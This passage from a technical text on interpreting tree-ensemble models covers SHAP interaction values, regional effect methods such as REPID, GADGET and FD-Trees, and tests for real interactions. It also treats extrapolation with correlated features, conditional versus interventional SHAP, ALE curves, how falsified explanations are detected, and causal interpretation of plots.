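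The choice between path-dependent and interventional averages also affects interaction values. For the row with both features above 0, path-dependent averages give a pair part of 0.5 instead of 2, because the walk down the tree treats much of the joint effect as information that the two features share. The main parts are 4 for the feature at the root and 1 for the other. Lundberg and colleagues compute path-dependent interaction values by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature known throughout and once with it unknown. The running time is proportional to p · T · L · D², which is p times that of ordinary SHAP values. This is still far faster than sampling. They estimated that low-variance sampling of the interaction values for their kidney-disease data would take more than three years of processor time.

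### Blood pressure and age in the mortality model

Lundberg and colleagues applied these values to their mortality model. The data come from a US health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974 and a follow-up study that recorded who had died by 1992. After cleaning, the dataset had 79 features for 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had a recorded date of death. The model uses boosted trees of depth at most 4 to predict the log hazard of death.

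At a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP values range from 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplies the predicted hazard by about 1.2 for some people and 1.8 for others, with the higher figures among the young. To check whether age explained this spread, Lundberg and colleagues plotted the SHAP interaction values between blood pressure and age in one panel and the rest of the SHAP value for blood pressure in another. The interaction with age accounted for most of the spread. Colouring the points by age could not have shown this, because features correlated with age produce similar colour patterns.

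The result holds on the log scale and may reverse for absolute risk. In the same model, men and women differ by about 0.6 on that scale, which corresponds to roughly seven years of age. If that rate applied at all ages, someone 30 years older would have about 13 times the hazard. Taking the younger person's hazard as 1, a reading of 180 would then add 0.8 for the younger person and 0.22 × 13, or about 2.9, for the older one. It would be wrong to conclude from the SHAP plot that high blood pressure causes more extra deaths among the young.

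The model gives men a higher risk than women at every age, and the ordinary SHAP values for sex show little more than that. The interaction values for sex and age show that the gap changes over a lifetime and is widest at 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that men's higher rate of cardiovascular deaths near that age could be the reason, but they didn't test this explanation.

These values are path-dependent, and age and blood pressure rise together, so how the values divide into main effects and pairwise interactions depends partly on the structure of the trees. Trees of depth 4 can also combine up to four features, and pairwise values cannot fully describe interactions among three or more.

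### Interactions of three or more features

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extends path-dependent interaction values to groups of features of any size. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, goes through each tree once and uses polynomials to track the subsets. If the analyst stops at a chosen group size, the values of the basic index don't add up to the prediction, so the paper also offers a version that redistributes them so that they do.

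A prediction from a model of California house prices shows what including pairs of features can add to an explanation. Ordinary SHAP values gave a large contribution to longitude, which reflects the distance from the ocean, and a positive one to latitude. Once the explanation included pairs, most of latitude's contribution moved to the pair of latitude and longitude, because the model was using the house's exact location rather than how far north it was.

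However, the number of interaction values grows quickly with the size of the group. The mortality model's 79 features form 3,081 pairs and 79,079 groups of three. Few people would read that many values for even one row, so higher-order values are most useful when the analyst already suspects that a particular group of features interacts.

### Splitting the rows into regions

An analyst can divide the rows into groups within which the interactions are weak, instead of adding more terms to the explanation. For the function whose slope changes sign, the effect of x2 is described completely by two PDPs, one for the rows with x3 below 0 and one for the rest. The condition that separates the groups also shows that x2 interacts with x3 and gives the threshold at which the effect changes.

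REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection), which Herbinger published with two co-authors in 2022, finds such groups with a decision tree. An ordinary regression tree looks for splits that make the outcomes in each group similar. REPID looks for splits that make the centred ICE curves similar:

1. For one chosen feature, compute the mean-centred ICE curves of all rows.
2. At each grid value, take the squared distance of every curve from the average curve, and add these up over the rows and the grid. The total measures how much the curves differ.
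3. Try every threshold of every other feature. For each, divide the rows into two groups and compute the total again within each group, using the group's own average curve.
4. Keep the split that gives the lowest sum of the two totals, and repeat the search within each group.

For x2 in the example, the average squared distance is 8.3 before any split. Splitting on x1 leaves it unchanged. Splitting on x3 at 0.5 lowers it only to 5.6, because one group still mixes rising and falling curves. Splitting on x3 at 0 lowers it to zero. This measure compares the curves themselves, so it detects differences that the ICE-based spread misses by comparing only how much each curve varies.

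REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, and the regions usually differ between features. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), a later method by Herbinger and colleagues, adds up the totals for several features before it chooses a split, so one set of regions serves all of them. If the analyst lets GADGET split on every feature that interacts with the chosen ones, it can in principle remove all the differences between curves. In practice the analyst stops it earlier, with a maximum depth, a minimum number of rows per region or a minimum improvement per split, because a reader can't take in dozens of regions.

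GADGET can also work with SHAP values. It fits a smooth curve to the SHAP dependence plot in each region and looks for splits that bring the points close to the curve. SHAP values contain only small shares of interactions among three or more features, so GADGET can overlook these. Herbinger and colleagues tested this by training XGBoost on 30 simulated datasets in which the effect of x1 depended on x3, then on x4 or x5, and in one branch also on x2. GADGET always split on x3 first. It went on to the correct next features in 90% of the runs when it used ICE curves, but in only 10% when it used SHAP values computed once at the start. When GADGET recomputed the SHAP values within each region after every split, which takes more computation, the figure rose to 87%. Recomputing works because, once x3 is fixed within a region, a three-way interaction that includes it becomes a two-way one.

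FD-Trees, short for functional decomposition trees, make one set of regions for several explanation methods at once. Laberge and colleagues start from their result that the PDP, SHAP values and permutation importance can disagree only if the model contains interactions. Any split that weakens the interactions should therefore bring all three closer together. One of their criteria is the average squared difference between the model and the sum of its main effects:

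average of [f(x) − g₀ − Σ g_j(x_j)]²

For the four-cell tree, the difference is 4 in 80 rows and −1 in 20, so the criterion is (80 · 16 + 20 · 1) / 100 = 13. After a split on x2 at 0, the prediction depends only on x1 in one region and is constant in the other, so the criterion falls to zero. The analyst then computes every explanation separately in each region, using only that region's rows as background data. Another criterion is the average squared gap between the centred PDP and the centred ICE curve at each row's own value. To choose an FD-Tree's splits, the program needs one large table of predictions, which it computes before it grows the tree, but no SHAP values.

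### Testing FD-Trees on forests and boosted trees

Laberge and colleagues tested the method on three regression datasets (bike rentals, California house prices and the movement of a robot arm) and three classification datasets. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model on each dataset with five random seeds, which gave 60 models. For each model, they grew trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 with each of three criteria (their own two and the one GADGET uses for ICE curves), which gave 540 trees.

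Disagreement can fall after splitting just because predictions vary less within a region than in the whole dataset, which shrinks all the explanations and the differences between them. Even random splits reduced the disagreement. Laberge and colleagues therefore used as baselines both random trees and ordinary regression trees, which make the predictions within each region as similar as possible. The regression trees produced the smallest explanations, but the FD-Trees reduced the disagreement significantly more than either baseline, so weakening the interactions had an effect beyond shrinking the explanations.

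The choice of criterion mattered less. The three criteria were compared twice on each dataset, once for individual rows and once for overall importance. They differed significantly in seven of the 12 comparisons, and the criterion based on the gap between the PDP and the ICE curve did best in all seven.

The experiment measured agreement between methods and did not test whether people understood the models better. A reader of regional explanations has to remember how each region is defined and study a separate set of plots for it, which Laberge and colleagues accept as a necessary drawback. The search is greedy. It takes the best single split at each step, so it can miss a pair of splits that would help only together. If the tree splits on the plotted feature, the SHAP values jump at the border between regions because the background data change there, even where the model's prediction doesn't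 jump.

### Testing whether an interaction is real

All the methods so far describe the fitted model. That is enough for an analyst who only wants to know how the model will behave, because even an interaction fitted to noise affects future predictions. To learn about houses or patients, the analyst needs to know how often a model trained on data without an interaction would show one this strong.

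Goldstein and colleagues answer it with a line-up, named after the police procedure:

1. Fit an additive model, made up of one function of the feature of interest and one function of all the others.
2. Create an artificial outcome for each row by adding a randomly reassigned residual to the additive model's prediction. In these data, the feature has no interactions.
3. Train the original algorithm on the artificial outcomes and draw the ICE plot.
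4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 artificial plots, and put the real plot among them at random.
5. Ask a viewer to pick out the plot that looks different.

If the feature has no interactions in the data, the viewer has a one-in-20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 5% level.

Goldstein and colleagues used this test on the depression trial. An additive linear analysis had found no significant difference between cognitive therapy and paroxetine, while the ICE curves went up for some patients and down for others. With only 156 patients and 37 features besides the treatment, a flexible model could easily produce such a pattern from noise. But the real plot stood out clearly from the 19 artificial ones, so they rejected the hypothesis that the treatment effect was additive.

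The same test gave weaker evidence of an interaction in a neural network that predicted the quality of white wines. The real plot of ICE curves for acidity (pH) was one of the two most extreme of the 20, but a viewer could easily have picked the other one. Someone who saw only the real plot would have taken the curves' different shapes as strong evidence of an interaction.

The trial result is encouraging, but the people who judged the line-up had already seen the real plot. An analyst should show the line-up to someone who hasn't. A line-up of 20 also can't give a p-value below 0.05. The test shows only that the treatment interacts with some other feature, not that this feature is marital status, which Goldstein and colleagues used to colour the curves. For a stricter test, an analyst can replace the viewer with a number, such as REPID's measure of how much the curves differ, and compare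 the real value with those from several hundred artificial datasets.

Herbinger and colleagues designed a numerical procedure called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection) for choosing which features to give to GADGET. PINT shuffles the outcomes among the rows, retrains the model and measures how much each feature's centred curves or SHAP values differ between rows. After 100 or 200 rounds, it flags the features for which this difference is larger in the real model than in 95% of the shuffled rounds. Shuffling the outcomes leaves the correlations between features intact, so PINT accounts for false interactions that those correlations help to create.

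In a simulation with four features, only x1 and x2 interacted, and x3 was nearly a copy of x2. With either ICE curves or SHAP values, PINT flagged only x1 and x2 as interacting in all 30 runs at both sample sizes. In another simulation, Herbinger and colleagues made the outcome pure noise and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. PINT flagged each feature in about 5% of runs, as intended. These models were support vector machines, not trees, but the procedure also works on a forest. For a random forest of 500 trees that detected spam from 57 features, a first check of the ICE curves left 30 features, and PINT reduced them to 12. GADGET then divided the data into five regions, which reduced the differences between those features' curves by 67%.

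PINT's weakness is that shuffling the outcome removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so it compares the real model with models of data in which no feature has an effect. Herbinger and colleagues show that the error rate stays at 5% only if the algorithm is no more likely to find a false interaction in the real data than in the shuffled data. Tree ensembles may not always meet this condition, because they build strong additive effects from nested splits, which can leave small false interactions that would not arise in data without any effects. The line-up keeps the main effects in its artificial data, so it is the better test for a single important feature. PINT is more practical for screening many features, since each round of retraining covers all of them.

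A more direct test is to retrain the model with the interaction forbidden and compare the errors on new data. Herbinger and colleagues credit this approach to Sorokina and colleagues, who published it in 2008. It is easy to do for boosted trees with XGBoost's interaction constraints, which Mayer used to keep two features additive. The analyst trains both versions on the same cross-validation folds, tunes each one separately, and compares their errors fold by fold. If the restricted model predicts just as well, the analyst has no reason from these data to believe in the interaction and can keep the simpler model. Friedman's comparison of two-leaf and three-leaf trees on the garnet data tested all interactions at once in this way, and the clear drop in error is good evidence that some of them were real.

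This test can fail when features are correlated. Suppose x1 interacts with x2, and x3 is nearly a copy of x2. If the analyst forbids only the pair x1 and x2, the trees can use x1 and x3 instead, and the error hardly changes. The analyst would then wrongly dismiss the interaction. To detect it, the analyst would have to forbid x1 from combining with either x2 or x3.

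## Handling correlated features

Large houses usually have many rooms. When features are correlated like this, some combinations of their values are rare or missing in the training data, but ICE curves and interventional SHAP values rely on the model's predictions for them. An ICE curve for floor area keeps the number of rooms fixed, so the curve for a one-room flat includes a prediction for a one-room home of 300 square metres. Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features from background rows, so it can combine the floor area of a villa with the room count of a studio. The model's predictions for such homes are extrapolations, and there are no nearby training rows to check them against.

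An ICE plot shows each prediction as a separate point, so the analyst can see where a curve leaves the data. A SHAP value averages predictions into one number. With 10 features, the Shapley formula uses 1,024 sets of known features, and all but two of them (the empty set and the full set) require rows that mix values from two sources. The final value doesn't show how many of these rows were unrealistic or how much the unrealistic ones contributed.

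### A forest with an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built an example in which the model must extrapolate. They simulated 1,000 rows from

y = 10·x1² + 1(x2 ≥ 0) + noise

with both features between −1 and 1. The rows fall in equal shares into three of the four quadrants, and no row has both features above 0. Goldstein and colleagues then trained a random forest and drew the ICE curves for x1, with a dot at each row's observed value.

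The curves for rows with x2 above 0 have dots only where x1 is below 0, yet they rise to the right of 0 roughly in proportion to x1². They rise because some trees split only on x1 in this range, so they give these rows the same prediction as training rows with the same x1 and a negative x2. Other trees have already separated the rows with x2 above 0 and have no positive values of x1 left to split on, so their curves stay flat. The forest averages trees of both kinds.

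The rise happens to match the formula, but the training data would be the same if the outcome were constant or falling in the empty quadrant. Goldstein and colleagues expect other algorithms to extrapolate differently.

Extrapolation can change the sign of a SHAP value. Suppose two models reproduce the noise-free formula exactly wherever data can occur. In the empty quadrant, model A still follows the formula, while model B predicts 1. For a row with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = −0.5, both models predict 6.4, and the average prediction is 3.67.

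| Model | Version of SHAP | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | interventional | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| B | interventional | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| A or B | conditional | 2.90 | −0.17 |

A third of the background rows have x2 above 0, so when only x1 is known, a third of the predictions that interventional SHAP averages come from the empty quadrant. As a result, x2 has a negative SHAP value for model A and a positive one for model B, although the two models agree on every row that can occur. On an ICE plot of x1, the same difference would appear as curves that rise or stay flat where there are no dots. Conditional SHAP, described below, gives the same values for both models because it never uses the empty quadrant.

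### Extrapolation after shuffling a feature

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) used simulated data with known effects to measure how far extrapolation distorts explanations. A later version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), appeared in a statistics journal. The main experiment used ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10. Only x1 and x2 could be correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9.

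Hooker and Mentch ran 50 simulations with 2,000 rows each. They fitted random forests, neural networks and linear regressions, then ranked the features by permutation importance, shuffling one feature's values at a time. With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the correct order. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same weight, and often above x9, which has a larger weight. The linear regressions still gave the correct order.

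Correlated features can distort PDP and ICE curves when a flexible model has to predict where it has no data. Correlation alone doesn't cause the error. Hooker and Mentch prove that the curves of a linear regression have the slope of the fitted coefficient however strongly the features are correlated. In their tests with 100 to 5,000 rows, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

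A smaller simulation used a forest with 200 training rows. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1, so hardly any rows combined a high x1 with a low x2. A leaf that covers this corner averages rows from elsewhere, either where both features are high or where both are low. This varies between trees, so the forest's prediction in the corner lies in between. An ICE curve of x2 for a row with a high x1 therefore falls as x2 falls, even though x2 has no effect on the outcome.

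The ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where the data supported them. Outside that range, the neural networks' curves varied widely between simulations, while the forests' curves had a consistent bias. The error is harder to notice in a forest because retraining it with another random seed will probably produce the same false slope.

Hooker and Mentch recommend measuring a feature's importance by shuffling or removing it and then retraining the model, so that the model never predicts for unrealistic rows. In a forest that predicted the logarithm of hourly bike rentals from 14 features, temperature was important by the usual shuffling measure but quite unimportant after retraining. Retraining measures how much accuracy the model loses when it can use the remaining features instead, and features such as the season contain much of the same information as temperature. A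 low score after retraining therefore doesn't mean the original forest ignored temperature. For correlated pairs, Hooker and Mentch consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle both features together and then retrain.

### Conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations by filling in the unknown features only with values that fit the known ones. With the features in S known, it uses

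v(S) = average of f(X) among rows where the features in S have the known values

Path-dependent SHAP only approximates the conditional average, and its accuracy depends on the order of the splits. To get proper conditional values, the analyst must estimate how the unknown features are distributed given each set of known ones, which is much harder than drawing background rows.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposed several ways to estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. One treats the features as jointly normal and calculates the conditional distribution from their means and covariances. Another uses the training rows, giving more weight to rows whose known features are close to those of the row being explained. This second approach works well with few known features and worse with many, because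 hardly any training row is then close. The paper therefore also combined the two, using similar rows when up to three features were known and the normal distribution otherwise.

They tested the methods on simulated data for which they could compute the conditional values almost exactly. In one experiment, an XGBoost model predicted from ten correlated features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions. The average absolute errors per SHAP value were:

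| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| interventional averages | 1.182 |
| path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| normal distribution | 0.377 |
| similar training rows | 0.307 |
| similar rows and normal distribution combined | 0.199 |

The path-dependent values were no closer to the conditional values than the interventional ones were, so an analyst who wants conditional SHAP values shouldn't use TreeSHAP as a substitute. "Error" in the table means distance from the conditional values, so the table does not show that interventional values are wrong in general.

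A drawback of conditional SHAP is that it can credit a feature the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model's prediction is x1. For a row with both at 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. Because x2 determines x1, the conditional average given only x2 is already 1, so conditional SHAP splits the difference of 0.5 equally and gives each feature 0.25. Interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to x1 and nothing to x2.

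The four-cell tree uses both features, but conditional SHAP still moves credit between them. In the ten rows where only x1 is above 0, x1 has a conditional value of +2 and an interventional value of +0.5, and its ICE curve is flat. Conditional SHAP gives x1 more credit because a high x1 usually comes with a high x2, although not in these rows.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should use conditional or interventional averages. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages in 2017 and treated interventional ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the right quantity and warn against attempts to "improve" it.

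One argument for interventional SHAP distinguishes a real-world feature from the number entered into a program. Floor area and room count go together in real houses, but changing the floor area in a price calculator leaves the room count unchanged. Because the inputs directly cause the program's output, an explanation of the program should set the known inputs and let the others keep their usual joint distribution, as interventional SHAP does. It also gives no credit to an input that has no influence on the output, as most users would expect.

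Aas and colleagues instead start from the data, where features are rarely independent. They argue that ignoring this dependence can lead to very wrong explanations, even of a simple linear model. If someone knows only some of a row's values, the conditional average is the guess of the row's prediction with the smallest expected squared error. An average that includes one-room villas is a worse guess. Interventional values can also depend on parts of the model that no real row reaches, as in the empty quadrant.

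Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two kinds of SHAP value should depend on the application. They tested both with linear models in two settings.

Chen and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on a lending platform would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by observational SHAP values, then set the top-ranked features to their means one at a time and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know which features the lender's model uses. However, the test favours interventional values by design. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the output changes when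 the feature is set to its mean.

In the second setting, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. Conditional values spread credit across similar genes, which helps when the model has picked one of them more or less arbitrarily.

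An analyst can spread the credit by changing the model instead. Interventional SHAP values also recovered more of the true genes when the model was an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating conditional SHAP values took six hours.

Credit for unused features can also help an analyst find out whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that the developers left out. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people without giving it their body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. They note that simpler checks for correlation can also detect this kind of indirect reliance.

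*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, so a study with correlated features should state which one it used. For explaining a tree ensemble, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger case, because giving credit to an unused feature would mislead anyone trying to find out what the model does. But the model's predictions for unrealistic rows may still be unreliable, so an analyst who uses interventional values also has to check for extrapolation.

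### Cutting curves to the supported range

The easiest way to check for extrapolation is to look at the dots on an ICE plot, which mark each observation's actual feature value. In Goldstein and colleagues' neural network for white-wine quality, the predicted score for many wines with little alcohol fell as pH increased from low values, then rose again. The rising part had no dots, so they attributed it to extrapolation, probably from wines with more alcohol, whose scores rise with pH. In a random forest for diabetes, some of the steepest curves for skin thickness belonged mainly to younger people, and these curves were also extrapolations at high thickness values.

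Each curve has only one dot, so the analyst has to look at the dots of similar rows. Colouring the curves by the correlated feature makes this easier. In the empty-quadrant example, the dots together cover the whole range of x1, so the gap appears only when the rows with x2 above 0 have their own colour.

The analyst can also cut off each curve where the data end. Hooker and Mentch drew curves as solid lines where the feature's value was plausible given the row's other features, and as broken lines elsewhere. They knew the true distribution from their simulation. With real data, an analyst can estimate the range from similar rows:

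1. Choose the features most strongly correlated with the plotted one.
2. For each curve, find the 50 or so rows with the closest values of those features.
3. Draw the curve as a solid line between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the plotted feature among these rows, and leave out the rest or draw it dotted.

The choice of 50 rows is a judgement call, and the range can still contain gaps. But if most solid stretches are short, the data contain little information about what happens when this feature changes alone.

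Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts of the ICE curves to get a more reliable PDP can be badly misleading. Suppose a model's prediction equals x2, and x1 is strongly correlated with x2. Every ICE curve for x1 is flat. At high values of x1, however, only rows with a high x2 still have a solid line, so the average of the solid parts rises with x1. The plot would show the effect of x2 as if it were the effect of x1.

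### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this problem by averaging changes in the prediction instead of its level. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the method as an alternative to the PDP. It works as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of rows.
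2. For each row, predict the outcome twice, with the feature set to the lower and then to the upper end of the interval that contains the row. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Within each interval, average the differences between the two predictions.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

With z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on as the interval ends and n_k as the number of rows in interval k, the height at a value v is

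ALE(v) = Σ (1/n_k) · Σ [f(z_k, x_−j of row i) − f(z_{k−1}, x_−j of row i)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the inner sum runs over the rows in interval k. Each row's feature value moves only to the ends of its own interval, so the model mostly predicts for realistic combinations of features. Each difference compares two predictions for the same row, which cancels out the direct effects of the other features. In the last example, every difference is zero, so the ALE curve for x1 is correctly flat.

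Apley tested ALE on a regression tree with 100 leaves, fitted to 200 rows in which x1 and x2 were nearly equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². The PDP for x1 was much too high at low values of x1 because it included predictions for combinations of low x1 and high x2, where the tree had no data and its predictions were too high. The ALE curves were close to the true line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. They were also more accurate than the PDPs for neural networks trained on 50 simulated datasets with added noise.

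ALE also usually requires fewer predictions than a PDP. It needs two per row regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP needs one per row for each grid value. With 50 grid values, the PDP needs 25 times as many. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses ALE on a survival model, dividing each numeric feature into 20 intervals.

An analyst can draw the ALE curve and the mean-centred PDP on the same axes. If they agree, extrapolation has probably not distorted the average effect. A difference is harder to interpret because it can come from extrapolation or from an interaction between correlated features. For example, if a model predicts x1·x2 and both features are normally distributed around 0 with a positive correlation, the PDP of x1 is flat but its ALE curve is U-shaped. The curve has this shape because x2 usually has the same sign as x1, so raising x1 tends to lower the prediction when x1 is negative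 and raise it when x1 is positive. Apley sees no clear reason to call either curve the true main effect and recommends looking at the interaction as well.

Like PDPs, ALE curves are averages and can hide opposite effects. For the function whose slope changes sign, the ALE curve of x2 is flat. ALE is therefore useful for checking the PDP but doesn't replace the ICE curves. It can also be unreliable for near-duplicate features, since moving a value to the end of even a narrow interval can produce an unrealistic row. Narrower intervals reduce this risk but contain fewer rows, which makes the averages noisier.

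### Grouping features and comparing SHAP versions

If two features contain nearly the same information, how a method divides credit between them may mean little, but their combined credit is often more stable. In the empty-quadrant example, the SHAP values of x1 and x2 add up to 2.73 for both models and both versions of SHAP. This must happen in a model with only two features. With more features, credit can also shift between the correlated group and the other features, so adding the values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

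Aas and colleagues group features by clustering. They measure how closely each pair of features is related by the absolute value of Kendall's rank correlation, and merge the most closely related features step by step. They form the groups once for the whole dataset, so that explanations of different rows remain comparable, and then add up each row's SHAP values within each group.

One study computed SHAP values for groups of features in an XGBoost model of mortgage default. It merged the model's 28 features, such as the average and maximum balance of a customer's accounts, into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under conditional SHAP and lowered it most under interventional SHAP. Grouping made the explanation shorter but didn't settle which version of SHAP to use.

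Comparing versions shows which features this affects. In the same data, features that were almost independent of the others had similar values under both versions, while the values of two strongly dependent features differed widely. Interventional and path-dependent values are easy to compute and compare for tree ensembles. A large difference between them means that the explanation depends on how the method treats correlation. Close agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the effects of different tree layouts can cancel out. The R package shapr, by Aas and colleagues, offers conditional values as a third comparison.

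ICE curves can also treat features as a group. For example, an analyst can raise the floor area and set the number of rooms to a typical value for that area. The curve then shows the effect of changing both and should be labeled that way. Regional explanations sometimes help too. For the empty-quadrant data, splitting at x2 = 0 and using only each region's rows as background data leaves no combinations in the empty quadrant.

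### Deliberate manipulation

A dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic combinations to hide how a model works. The developer can change the model's predictions for them and leave the rest alone, which alters the explanation but hardly matters in practice because such rows almost never occur.

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows how to modify a model so that its PDPs are misleading. The modified model returns the original predictions for rows that look realistic and, for the other rows, returns values that give the average curve a desired shape. On data about car insurance claims and the risk of reoffending, this method could make a model that discriminated on a feature appear neutral in the PDP while keeping almost all of its original predictions. A single modified model could falsify several PDPs at once.

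SHAP has the same weakness. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier can detect the artificial rows that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, generate, and behave differently on them. The explanation then describes the model's behaviour on artificial rows and hides its behaviour on real ones. Xin and colleagues based their method on this work.

This matters where people use explanations as evidence. Xin and colleagues describe guidance for US insurance regulators under which insurers should submit plots of how each feature affects a tree-based pricing model's predictions. A regulator who receives only a PDP can't tell whether the developer has altered it in this way. ICE curves cut to the supported range and ALE curves should be harder to falsify, because they mostly use predictions for realistic rows, and changing those predictions would change the model's real decisions. It also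 helps if auditors compute the plots themselves from the model and data.

### Reading a curve as cause and effect

Even a curve without extrapolation describes the model, not necessarily the world. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie worked out when a PDP can also show a causal effect. As Xin and colleagues report their result, the PDP estimates the effect of a feature on the outcome if the other features in the model satisfy Judea Pearl's back-door criterion. This criterion has two parts:

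- None of the other features is itself a consequence of the plotted feature.
- The other features block every path that connects the plotted feature and the outcome through the plotted feature's causes. In the simplest case, the model includes all common causes of the two.

Under this condition, the average outcome after setting feature j to v is

average of E[y | x_j = v, x_−j of row i] over all rows

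where E[y | …] is the true average outcome for those feature values. The PDP has the same form, with the model's prediction in place of the true average. The model must therefore also be accurate for all the combinations involved, which it can't reliably be where there are no data.

The first part of the criterion is easy to violate, and analysts can rarely check it from the data alone. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from exercise and body weight. Exercise affects weight, so a curve that holds weight fixed shows only the direct effect of exercise and omits its effect through weight loss. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) separates the direct effect from the total effect and shows that the two can have different shapes. To plot the total effect, the analyst has to specify how the other features respond.

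*Causality Learning* (2020) notes that Zhao and Hastie used both PDPs and ICE curves for causal questions. A causal ICE curve still shows the average outcome expected for people with the same feature values, and one person may respond differently. In the depression trial from Goldstein and colleagues, randomly assigning patients to therapy or the drug would ensure that treatment had no common causes with the outcome. This would support a causal reading of the treatment curves, but not the conclusion that getting married changes how a patient responds to the drug, because marital status was not randomly assigned.

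Interpreting a SHAP value causally requires more assumptions than interpreting an ICE curve causally. Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP describes how a model's inputs causally affect its output, but they explicitly exclude causal relations between the features in the real world. The Shapley formula also sets many different groups of features to known values, so a causal interpretation needs a valid causal effect for every group, not just for one feature. If changing one feature would change others, the analyst also has to decide which feature gets credit for the indirect effect.

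*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal diagram to decide how to fill in the unknown features. They take the values they would have if someone had set the known features. The results depend on the diagram. For example, suppose a model's output is simply x2, and x1 and x2 are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. In the row being explained, both equal 1. If x1 causes x2, setting x1 to 1 raises the expected x2 to 0.8, and the causal Shapley values are 0.4 for x1 and 0.6 for x2. If a third factor causes both, setting x1 does not change x2, and the values are 0 and 1, the same as for interventional SHAP. The model, the row and the correlation are identical in both cases, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to choose the diagram.

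## What to expect from random forests and from boosted trees

A random forest and a boosted model trained on the same data can have nearly the same error and still produce different SHAP and ICE plots. Many of the differences come from how each algorithm builds its trees. The table lists the usual differences between a forest of fully grown trees and a boosted model of small trees.

| | Random forest | Boosted trees |
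|---|---|---|
| ICE curves | many small steps, seldom parallel | fewer, sharper steps; parallel if each tree has one split |
| SHAP dependence plot | scatter from interactions of many features | scatter from interactions of at most d features, for trees of depth d |
| A real jump in the outcome | a steep ramp | a sharp step |
| Highest and lowest predictions | too close to the average | closer to the outcomes, sometimes beyond them |
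| Credit for correlated features | fairly even | often concentrated on one feature |
| Beyond the training data | flat | flat |

### Tree depth and interactions

A tree of depth d tests at most d features on the way to any leaf, so neither the tree nor a sum of such trees can contain an interaction of more than d features. This limit is usually much stricter than the limit set by the number of leaves. A tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves and 63 splits, but it combines at most 6 features at once. At depth 1 there are no interactions, and Mayer proved that the SHAP plots then have the same shape as the ICE curves. At depth 2, the model contains only main effects and pairwise interactions.

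XGBoost limits trees to a depth of 6 by default. LightGBM limits them to 31 leaves but sets no limit on depth, so a lopsided tree could combine up to 30 features. An analyst who wants to cap the order of interactions in LightGBM has to set the maximum depth as well.

Random forests usually don't cap tree depth. With 10,000 training rows, each tree trains on about 6,320 distinct rows, and a tree that gives each of them its own leaf needs at least 13 levels. A path through it can therefore involve 13 features. Since a feature's SHAP value includes only a tenth of a ten-feature interaction, the ICE curves of a deep forest can differ greatly between rows while the SHAP points stay fairly close to the PDP. But much of this high-order structure is noise from individual trees' samples, and averaging the trees cancels a good part of it, so a forest's plots are not always more scattered than those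 of a boosted model of depth 6.

### Steps, flat ends and predictions near the average

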